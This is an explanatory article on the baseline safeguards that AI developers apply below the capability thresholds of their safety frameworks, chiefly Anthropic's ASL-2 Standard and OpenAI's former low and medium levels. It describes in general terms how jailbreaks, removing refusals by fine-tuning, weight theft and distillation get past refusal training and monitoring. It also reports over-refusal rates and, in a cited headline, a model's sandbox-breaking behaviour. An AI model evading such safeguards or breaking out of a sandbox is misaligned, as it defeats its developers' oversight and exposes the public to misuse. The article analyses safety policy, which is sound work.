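# Baseline safeguards for AI models below the capability thresholds of developers' safety frameworks

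## Capability thresholds and the safeguards below them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the model abilities that could contribute to a disaster, describes how it will test for them, and commits to protections for any model that has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and OpenAI published its own in December. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have joined them since. Twelve frameworks were public by December 2025, according to METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

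Most of these frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. A model below the threshold still has protections, chiefly training to refuse harmful requests, a usage policy and routine detection of misuse. Developers accept this lighter baseline because they judge that such a model could not contribute much to severe harm even with no safeguards. This reasoning leaves open when the baseline is enough and how anyone, including the developer, would know that a model is below the threshold.

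### The if-then rule

Under a safety framework, if a model has a specified capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one such capability is giving meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI calls this level High, and a model that reaches it needs strong safeguards against misuse before release. A further level, Critical, covers abilities such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum capability a model would need to follow one of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm.

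In each case, an ability found in testing triggers the stronger safeguards, so the developer does not have to wait for an attack. The rule also lets the developer release a model with only the baseline safeguards if it lacks that ability. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put both parts of the rule in one provision. The company could deploy a model under its baseline, the ASL-2 Standard, if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or deploy a model that had passed a threshold once the stronger ASL-3 safeguards were in place. The first condition requires a margin, so a model just short of a threshold may not qualify.

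ASL stands for AI Safety Level. When Anthropic (2023) announced the policy, it compared the scheme with the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the comparison is imperfect. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI levels covered systems that nobody had yet built. Developers therefore had to write thresholds before the evidence was available, and they have rewritten them several times.

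METR's survey of twelve frameworks found that all of them included measures to protect deployed models, but only nine set capability thresholds. The exceptions were Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Magic and xAI had thresholds without that intention, and a threshold is of little use if testing can miss the capability it covers.

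### How large a harm counts

The frameworks address harm on a very large scale. The first version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) concerned catastrophes that kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that an AI model directly causes and would not have happened without it. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses the same figures but counts grave injuries as well as deaths.

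OpenAI sets further conditions for tracking a type of capability closely. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. On a plain reading, this last condition excludes damage that builds up slowly and that society can correct along the way, such as consumer fraud, even if the total is large.

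Other company policies cover harms less severe than those the thresholds address. Anthropic described its 2023 commitments as complementary to its work on misinformation, bias and toxicity, and OpenAI notes that its wider set of safeguards covers many harms of lesser severity. A model far below every threshold may still be quite capable of helping somebody write a scam or track a former partner.

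Developers also make the judgement separately for each domain of risk. METR found that the most common domains are biological weapons (often grouped with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones), cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. Models can advance faster in one domain than in another. A model can be capable enough in virology to pass the first biological threshold but still be a poor substitute for an AI researcher, in which case it needs strong safeguards for biological weapons but not for the automation of AI research.

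### The protections themselves

Refusal training is the baseline safeguard built into the model itself. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model does not consistently refuse dangerous requests, so developers use several methods to teach it to do so. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example conversations in which harmful requests are refused, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make such refusals more likely.

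In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then uses its scores to reinforce good answers from the original model. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces much of the human rating of harmfulness with a list of written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers, and an AI system then supplies the comparisons for the reinforcement stage.

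All of these methods can make a model refuse harmless requests. A model that turns down every question about poisons is of no use to a toxicologist, so developers count wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2026, wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests in the company's tests, compared with 3.05% for its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). As an alternative to outright refusal, OpenAI also trains its models to give "safe completions", which help as much as they can while leaving out the dangerous part.

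A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model, and the developer enforces it with warnings, restrictions and account bans. The policy matters for misuse that can't be detected from a single prompt, such as an influence campaign whose individual messages all look innocent. Enforcement then depends on someone noticing the pattern, which is the purpose of routine misuse detection.

A classifier guard is a separate model that screens prompts or answers and can block them. The guards on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the user then receives an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Models below the capability thresholds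 can also have classifiers. Anthropic's 2023 baseline included one that identified harmful prompts and answers. The stronger safeguards required above the thresholds differ in how reliably the classifiers block, how rigorously the developer has tested them, and what other safeguards accompany them.

Refusal training needs the support of other safeguards because of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it has learned to refuse. A jailbreak may be a single prompt or a long conversation that gradually approaches the forbidden subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, describes tests of both kinds. In the conversational test, an automated attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed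 at least once with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but a low failure rate per prompt is still weak evidence that a model can withstand a patient attacker. OpenAI runs these tests without its production classifiers, so they measure refusal training alone.

### Uplift and helpful-only models

Whether a model has reached a threshold depends more on the uplift it provides than on the knowledge it contains. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using the model, compared with a stated baseline of other tools. A model that repeats a textbook account of anthrax provides almost no uplift, because people can already find the textbook in a library.

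A model's added risk therefore depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's 2023 policy used search engines and textbooks as its baseline and expressly excluded other companies' language models. If those models were included, each developer could cite its rivals' dangerous models as proof that its own added no risk, and risk could gradually rise across the industry. The policy also allowed for a model that once needed ASL-3 protection to qualify later for ASL-2 if biological or cyber defences improved.

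Uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic asks experts to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and to score that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert's). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a median score of 2 from the biologists. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

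Refusals make the measurement harder still, because a model that declines to answer looks like a model that does not know. Developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version with refusals removed or minimised. Where OpenAI tests an ordinary version, it may instead count every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological threat, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% as it stood and 90.00% with refusals counted as successes. The adjustment moved its score from below OpenAI's 80% line for concern to above it.

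### Which models were below the thresholds in late 2026

For the first year and a half, the baseline safeguards covered every model. In April 2025, OpenAI still wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. The following month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because its tests could not rule out the degree of uplift in biological weapons that would require them (*System card*, 2025).

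Small models needed only baseline safeguards for a while. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a compact model, under ASL-2 in October 2025, as The Decoder's *Anthropic claims to lower the entry barrier for advanced AI models* reported, while the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 had ASL-3 protection. A year later, its successor, Haiku 5.5, did not qualify for the baseline. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) treats Haiku 5.5 as able to help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, a threshold it now calls CB-1. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, when it can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds.

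| Model | Treated as having reached | Judged not to have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | No threshold requiring ASL-3 | ASL-3 thresholds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | CB-1 | CB-2; automated research |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | CB-1 | CB-2; automated research |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | High in biology and chemistry; Critical in cybersecurity | Critical in biology and chemistry; High in AI self-improvement |
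| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September 2026) | High in biology and chemistry; High in cybersecurity | Critical in both; High in AI self-improvement |

OpenAI's smaller models show the same change. OpenAI had already treated all three members of its GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. It still treats the newer GPT-6 Luna as High in both domains, although the model passed the indicative mark on only two of four biological tests and solved none of the problems in one test of exploiting recently disclosed software flaws. Small size and low price are no longer reliable signs that a model is below the threshold. Among current products from these two companies, the baseline now applies less to whole models than to the domains in which a model remains below the threshold, most clearly AI research. Baseline safeguards must also still address ordinary misuse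 of above-threshold models, such as requests for help with stalking, which a filter for weapons questions would not stop.

The boundary has become less sharp, and safeguards are now closer to a sliding scale than to a rule with two outcomes. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 but still restricted its use for dual-use biology research. In cybersecurity, Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of a set of multi-stage attack challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 lighter restrictions than its larger models but stricter ones than Haiku 4.5 had.

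Many of the placements in the table's middle column are precautionary: the developer has not shown that the model is dangerous but cannot rule it out. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, some weeks before it classed GPT-6 Astra at that level. Wrongly placing a model above the threshold does fairly little harm, since the main effect is that some requests are blocked. Wrongly placing one below it is the more serious error, and the evidence for those placements is open to dispute.

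An outside review by MCNAIR found that Anthropic's decision to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 rested mostly on the model's failures of judgement and originality in exercises with human testers, which are slow to run and hard to quantify. The AI research threshold is more sharply disputed. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below it partly because the company had seen no sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of its own progress. When Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing a METR estimate, published days earlier, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. That range includes values on both sides of the threshold of 2, so it cannot settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. The estimate also concerned a different internal model, though one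 that Mowshowitz considered reasonably close in ability.

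## Anthropic's ASL-2 Standard

In September 2023, Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI systems into levels of risk. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018 or a program trained only to play chess, and it required no safeguards. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed a low-level ability to act on its own. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 but promised to write the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model.

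From ASL-2 upwards, each level had two sets of measures. Deployment measures govern how customers and staff use a model. Containment measures, called security measures in later versions of the policy, protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply.

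### The original definition

Anthropic assigned two kinds of model to ASL-2, judging each as if it had no safeguards. One kind can provide information related to catastrophic misuse, but nothing that raises the risk much beyond what a search engine already allows. The other can provide dangerous information that is hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be useful in practice.

These descriptions are not equally reassuring. A model that only repeats public knowledge gives little extra help to anyone, whereas unreliability protects mainly against misuse by beginners. Suppose a model gives correct advice on a difficult laboratory step once in five attempts. A novice cannot tell which answer is right, but a trained biologist might. The next model may also be right four times in five.

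Anthropic's leading model at the time was Claude 2. The company had red-teamed it, with testers acting as attackers, and estimated that it gave dangerous information of the kind a search engine can find, and sometimes information that was harder to find but unreliable. The model did not appear to pose a significant risk of catastrophe, either through misuse or by copying itself without human help. Anthropic therefore placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought other companies' leading models probably belonged there too. It also warned of a real risk that the next generation would reach ASL-3. Anthropic first released a model with ASL-3 safeguards twenty months later.

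The definition covered abilities a model could gain as well as those it already had. A model counted as ASL-3 rather than ASL-2 if it could gain the dangerous ability through further work, such as fine-tuning or connecting it to software tools, that cost less than 1% of its total training cost.

ASL-2 changed little in practice. Anthropic wrote that its commitments did not alter current uses of Claude, beyond safety practices it already followed, and that the ASL-2 deployment measures overlapped heavily with voluntary promises it and other companies had made to the White House that July. The measures addressed what Anthropic called trust and safety, legal and ethical risks. Anthropic did not intend them to prevent catastrophes, because by its definition an ASL-2 model carried no significant risk of causing one. A jailbreak of an ASL-2 model is therefore acceptable to some degree under the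 standard, provided that Anthropic has classified the model correctly.

### The deployment measures

The fullest list of ASL-2 measures is in an appendix to version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect in May 2025. The list has four deployment items and six security items.

Under the first deployment item, Anthropic publishes a model card for each significant new model and enforces a usage policy. The model card describes the model's capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. The usage policy must at least restrict content that could threaten humanity's survival or cause direct and severe harm to individuals. Anthropic's actual policy is much broader and also prohibits spreading misinformation, inciting violence and committing fraud.

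Anthropic also trains its models to refuse to help cause harm, using Constitutional AI or an improved technique, and uses other AI models to detect misuse and enforce the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went through reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*. In 2023 the detection classifier ran on Anthropic's chat service, its API and its distribution partners' platforms. The 2025 list requires "model enhanced" detection without naming a classifier or specifying where the detection must run.

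The third item protects refusal training from fine-tuning by customers. A business may train a model further on its own examples, for instance to match the tone of its support desk, and this can weaken the model's refusals. Anthropic therefore filters customers' training data for harmful material, then runs automated tests to check that the model still behaves harmlessly. Anthropic wrote in its ASL-3 requirements that fine-tuning would probably make safeguards easy to bypass or remove, so a model might be unable to pass red-teaming if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation.

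Anthropic allowed a few exceptions, negotiated case by case, in which it switched off the fine-tuning protections. Each exception had to be for an extremely low-risk use and involve Anthropic's own personnel.

The last deployment item covers finding failures after release. Users must have a clear way to report harmful or dangerous answers within the product, and a bug bounty rewards outsiders who find universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, so it does more damage than a trick that extracts one answer. The 2023 list of ASL-2 deployment measures included the reporting channels but no jailbreak bounty, so the baseline grew stronger in this respect as the models under it grew more capable.

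### The security measures

The ASL-2 Security Standard calls for a system that can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". It covers six areas:

- **Supply chain.** Anthropic regularly reviews its vendors and suppliers, keeps software up to date and automates compliance checks where it can.
- **Offices.** Visitor logs and access restrictions protect equipment on site, and staff use strong authentication, such as physical security keys, for highly sensitive work.
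- **Workforce.** Employees receive regular security training. A programme against insider threats ties each person's access to their job, and the company prepares for rapid response to incidents.
- **Compartmentalisation.** Anthropic separates its systems so that a break-in to one does not expose the rest. It restricts where staff may copy or store model weights.
- **Infrastructure.** The company encrypts disks, monitors its systems and manages access to them. It also seeks outside certification and pays for reports of security flaws.
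- **Operations.** Compliance drills and mandatory external reviews test whether these practices hold up in daily work.

A large software company would do much of this anyway, and the ASL-2 Security Standard has a commercial purpose as well as a public one. In 2023 Anthropic said it did not think that merely possessing its current models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but that it would protect the weights as core intellectual property.

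Anthropic did not define an opportunistic attacker. Its ASL-3 Security Standard indicates who might get past the baseline, since it requires stronger protection against activist hackers, organised criminals, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that attack many targets at once. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees.

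Refusal training and a usage policy account for only parts of two of the ASL-2 Standard's ten items. The items mostly describe activities and set few requirements for results. Anthropic could meet the deployment standard without showing that refusal training withstands any given number of attacks, or that automated detection catches any given share of misuse.

### What ASL-3 adds

Anthropic summarised the aim of the ASL-2 deployment measures as reducing "the prevalence of misuse". The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires evidence that the safeguards can withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability, and version 2.2 has seven criteria for assessing this.

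Anthropic must first map the threats and the routes an attacker could take, then build layered defences, each designed to catch misuse that gets past the one before. Red-teaming must show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to be able to consistently obtain information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. A model's safeguards can fail this test, although Anthropic did not specify the hours of testing, the testers' level of access or the pass mark. It said a suitable pass mark would depend on other factors, such as how quickly it could detect and respond to jailbreaks.

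Two further criteria apply after release. Anthropic must show that it will find and fix jailbreaks fast enough to stop them from meaningfully helping an attacker. It must also state in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range, and review the system's performance against it. ASL-2 requires only a channel for reports and a bounty. It sets no deadline for repairs and doesn't specify what would show that the safeguards are failing. The remaining criteria cover outside partners' platforms and trusted users, who may receive a version with fewer restrictions if other controls give equal assurance.

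Anthropic's October 2024 plans describe how the ASL-3 layers were meant to work together. Access controls adjust the safeguards to the customer. Classifiers score each prompt, and each answer as the model produces it, so they can stop a dangerous answer partway through. Slower monitoring follows, in which a cheap model might scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a more capable model. Finally, staff respond to newly discovered jailbreaks by retraining the classifiers or, if no fix is ready, by changing the model's instructions. Most of these techniques have some counterpart in the ASL-2 list, which already included refusals, automated detection and a bounty. ASL-3 arranges them in sequence and requires Anthropic to show that they are effective as a whole.

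An ASL-2 bounty relies on outsiders to report jailbreaks. For the biological weapons classifiers used above the thresholds, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks itself at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with bounties run between April and September, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

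Stronger written standards do not guarantee that the safeguards are running. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The likely harm is limited because the people involved were contractors rather than the general public, but Anthropic treats these filters as a central part of its ASL-3 protection.

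### Distillation and the narrower security standard

In version 2.0 of its policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic also removed the commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation and other large-scale attacks. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, copying some of its ability without access to its weights. The 2023 list of ASL-2 security measures had included monitoring for large-scale use of prompts to extract a model's details, with distillation as the example.

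Anthropic's reason, given in the policy's list of changes, was that distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but models under ASL-2 had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds. If a model cannot contribute much to a catastrophe, a distilled copy of it probably cannot either.

That reasoning is fairly strong for a single copied model, but it omits two things. First, a copier can combine answers from several models and add training of its own, so the result may be more capable than any one source. Anthropic recognised a similar problem with theft. When it tested whether a model was below the thresholds, it left some margin in case someone stole the model and built a more dangerous one from it, though it admitted that such effects are very hard to estimate. Second, ASL-2 relies on refusals, a usage policy and detection systems to counter ordinary misuse such as fraud and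 harassment. A distilled copy may lack the original's refusals, and Anthropic's usage policy and detection systems do not apply to it.

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If the accusation is right, large-scale distillation is a practical threat, but this doesn't show that removing the ASL-2 commitment made the copying possible. The accusation was about American models in general, and Anthropic's leading models had by then been under ASL-3 for more than a year, so many of the models involved may never have been under ASL-2. A company can also keep watching for distillation after it stops promising to.

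In version 2.2, the ASL-3 Security Standard addresses theft of a model's weights but does not mention distillation, even though Anthropic had named distillation as a concern for more capable models. Moving a model from ASL-2 to ASL-3 therefore did not restore the commitment the company had removed.

### What version 3 did to the levels

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 as version 3.0 and had amended it four times by July, when version 3.4 took effect. With the rewrite, Anthropic stopped using ASLs to set requirements for future models, though it states in version 3.4 that it still uses them to describe and distinguish the protections on existing ones. A specific list of controls had proved "overly rigid" for setting those requirements. The company now prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

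The main table in version 3.4 of the policy matches capabilities to protections. Its first row is the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, now called CB-1, and Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that reach it. The table has no row for less capable models, and the appendix that listed the ASL-2 measures is gone. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, which assesses the danger from all the company's public models together, still has a section on "ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels". But the only detailed public account of what ASL-2 requires is in a version of the policy that is no longer in force.

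One reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Under the old policy, a model stayed at ASL-2 only if Anthropic could make the case that it was well below the thresholds. Once the company could not make that case for biology, its new models moved above ASL-2 by default.

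The other reasons concerned the levels above ASL-3. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements. Anthropic also saw a collective action problem. If it stopped to build safeguards while competitors with weaker protections carried on, those competitors would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry.

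In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, found that the change had not lowered any existing protections but had weakened Anthropic's commitments to add stronger ones later. They were most concerned that the company had dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Their rather negative first reaction softened on closer reading, partly because the old promise had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They also valued the new Risk Reports, though they noted that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They feared that other companies would cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

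The finding that no existing protection was lowered is reassuring about February 2026, but less so about the future baseline, because Anthropic's written promise to maintain its safeguards applies to ASL-3. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since the company can change it at any time and the reader has to trust its judgement. This applies especially to the ASL-2 measures, because the policy no longer contains even a plan for them.

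Version 3 also changed which abilities can take a model out of the baseline. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the risk categories without explanation. The company also removed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which a model would have reached once it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. A model that could replace a junior researcher, but not greatly speed up the field, would now fall below the remaining threshold. This change matters less for customers because, under version 2.2, crossing the lower threshold required ASL-3 security and a written case about the risks of misaligned models, but left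 the ASL-2 deployment measures unchanged.

It has since become less clear that Anthropic as a company is below the higher threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based the determination on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, which is consistent with the later statement because that judgement concerned a single model.

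### Which Claude models are under ASL-2

When Claude Opus 4 became the first model under ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Claude Haiku 4.5, released that October, appears to be the last model Anthropic launched under ASL-2.

| Claude model | Released | Protections at release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | ASL-2, assigned that September |
| Claude 3 and 3.5 models; Sonnet 3.7 | March 2024 to February 2025 | ASL-2 |
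| Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | ASL-2 |
| Opus 4.1; Sonnet 4.5 | August and September 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 |
| Opus 5.5; Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Safeguards for CB-1 |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Safeguards for CB-1 |

Older models in the list are also being retired. Claude 3 Haiku, the small model of the 2024 generation, was retired on 20 April 2026 with Haiku 4.5 as its replacement, according to the model tracker page *Claude Haiku 3*. Haiku 4.5 was therefore still a recommended product under the baseline in 2026, though its successor is not.

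Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as the earlier Opus 5, including filters that block attempts to get help with known weapons. ASL-2 never required these filters, but even Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in the range, now has them. Opus 5.5 has broader restrictions, which also limit biology research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's weapons-related abilities using only automated tests, not the human expert trials it runs on its most advanced models.

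Anthropic has paused the general release of advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No more of these models will join the list for now. Version 3 did not require the pause, although an April amendment had made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

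## OpenAI's low and medium levels and their removal

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model would receive a rating of low, medium, high or critical in each of four risk categories: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, the ability to carry out chains of actions and obtain resources without supervision. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, which were below its threshold. A model below High now receives only a finding that it has not crossed the threshold, not a rating.

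### What low and medium meant

OpenAI described low as the level at which a category is not yet a significant problem. It called its estimates of the medium and higher levels speculative and expected to revise them.

| Level | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as a textbook or search engine | Helps only with tasks other than programming, such as translation or summarising confidential documents |
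| Medium | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in making a known weapon | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time that key tasks take |
| High | Lets anyone with basic training make a weapon, or lets an expert develop a new kind of threat | Finds and exploits valuable flaws in well-defended systems, or carries out a detailed attack plan, without human help |
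| Critical | Lets anyone at all make a known weapon, or lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in any software, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |

A medium model could therefore give real help to someone making a weapon. As examples of what it might offer an expert, OpenAI listed tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people usually pick up in the laboratory), supplier details, and distribution plans. OpenAI considered the added risk limited because experts already have the knowledge and have reputations to protect. The line between medium and high thus depended largely on who could use the help, whereas Anthropic's ASL-2 definition depended on whether the information was new and reliable.

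Concern for their reputation does not restrain every expert. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The letters did far less harm than OpenAI was trying to prevent, and there are many fewer experts than people who have taken an undergraduate biology course. Still, OpenAI's argument for tolerating medium capability relied partly on a judgement about how experts behave.

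In cybersecurity, OpenAI reasoned that attack skills are scarce and that people mostly learn them through experience. A model that speeds up or replaces a professional would therefore increase the number or quality of attacks. OpenAI rated this capability medium, so it could release a model that doubled the output of a criminal group. The medium level for persuasion also covered a model that could write as persuasively as a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, and the medium level for autonomy covered one that could rent a cloud server and complete a small freelance job.

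### Scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI planned to score each model twice in every category, before and after mitigation. For the first score, it would test the model without safeguards, using the best available prompts and versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. It would then repeat the tests with safeguards in place, which might include refusing requests, removing dangerous material from the training data, or limiting access to trusted customers. OpenAI could release a model only if its scores after mitigation were all medium or below, and could develop it further only if they were all high or below.

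A model could therefore qualify for release with a medium score for CBRN weapons after mitigation either because it couldn't help a novice make a weapon, however the novice phrased the request, or because it could help but refused. Jailbreaking a model that lacked the ability would gain the novice little, but jailbreaking one that refused would give the novice the help that OpenAI had classed as high. Stealing that model's weights or fine-tuning its refusals away would have the same effect.

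OpenAI took account of this difference in its security rules. A model that scored high before mitigation needed stronger protection against theft, however well its refusals worked. But the release rule depended only on the score after mitigation.

The method of obtaining that score was also weak. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the beta's approach to misuse safeguards "deeply confused" and pointed out that safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a forbidden question, so a model can score low on a test of dangerous knowledge and still reveal all of it under a jailbreak. OpenAI had said it would try to test the worst known case after mitigation as well, which could have included known jailbreaks, but it did not specify how many attacks the refusals had to withstand.

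In the beta's sample scorecard, which used invented results, a model completes some freelance tasks with assistance before mitigation and none afterwards. The score of zero might mean that the model has lost the ability or that it has declined to use it.

The framework required no more safeguards at medium than at low. OpenAI listed system cards, red-teaming, refusals and monitoring for jailbreaks as its existing practices, and added requirements only at high and above. The two lower levels served mainly as an early warning. OpenAI hoped that tracking gradual increases would help it prepare early for growing threats, since some protections, such as hardened security, take a long time to build.

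In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz was glad that the beta existed and said it had exceeded his expectations, but he found it very vague in several places and thought it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit.

### The ratings of 2024 and early 2025

The ratings OpenAI published in the system cards for its major releases rose quickly. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium in persuasion, by a narrow margin, and low in the other three categories. In December it rated o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, medium in persuasion and CBRN weapons. It rated the smaller o3-mini, released in January 2025, medium in those two categories and in model autonomy. In February it rated deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, medium in all four categories.

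The number of medium ratings had risen from one to four in about six months, but the framework had not required any new safeguards. These releases had the usual baseline of refusal training, usage policies and monitoring. OpenAI did improve the refusal training during this period by teaching its o-series models to reason about its safety policies before answering a suspicious prompt, a method it calls deliberative alignment.

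According to OpenAI, none of these models depended on its refusals to qualify for release. If the ratings were correct, the weakness in the release rule therefore had no practical effect while the rule was in force. Outsiders could not easily check the ratings. OpenAI had promised in the beta that independent third parties would audit the scores, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI ignored this commitment.

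### Version 2

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. It kept two thresholds, High and Critical, each with its own commitments. High covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that could create new ones (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

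OpenAI also stopped combining capability and safeguards in a single score. It now compiles a Capabilities Report, based on tests of a helpful-only model, and a separate Safeguards Report for models that need one. A model with High capability stays at High however reliably it refuses, so a rating below High now reflects capability alone. This is a clear improvement on the beta, in which good refusals could be mistaken for a lack of capability.

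Without the low and medium levels, a model that is no better than a textbook has the same status as one that gives experts substantial help. OpenAI's system cards still report individual test results, so a careful reader can follow the trend, but OpenAI no longer has to announce that a model has moved closer to the threshold.

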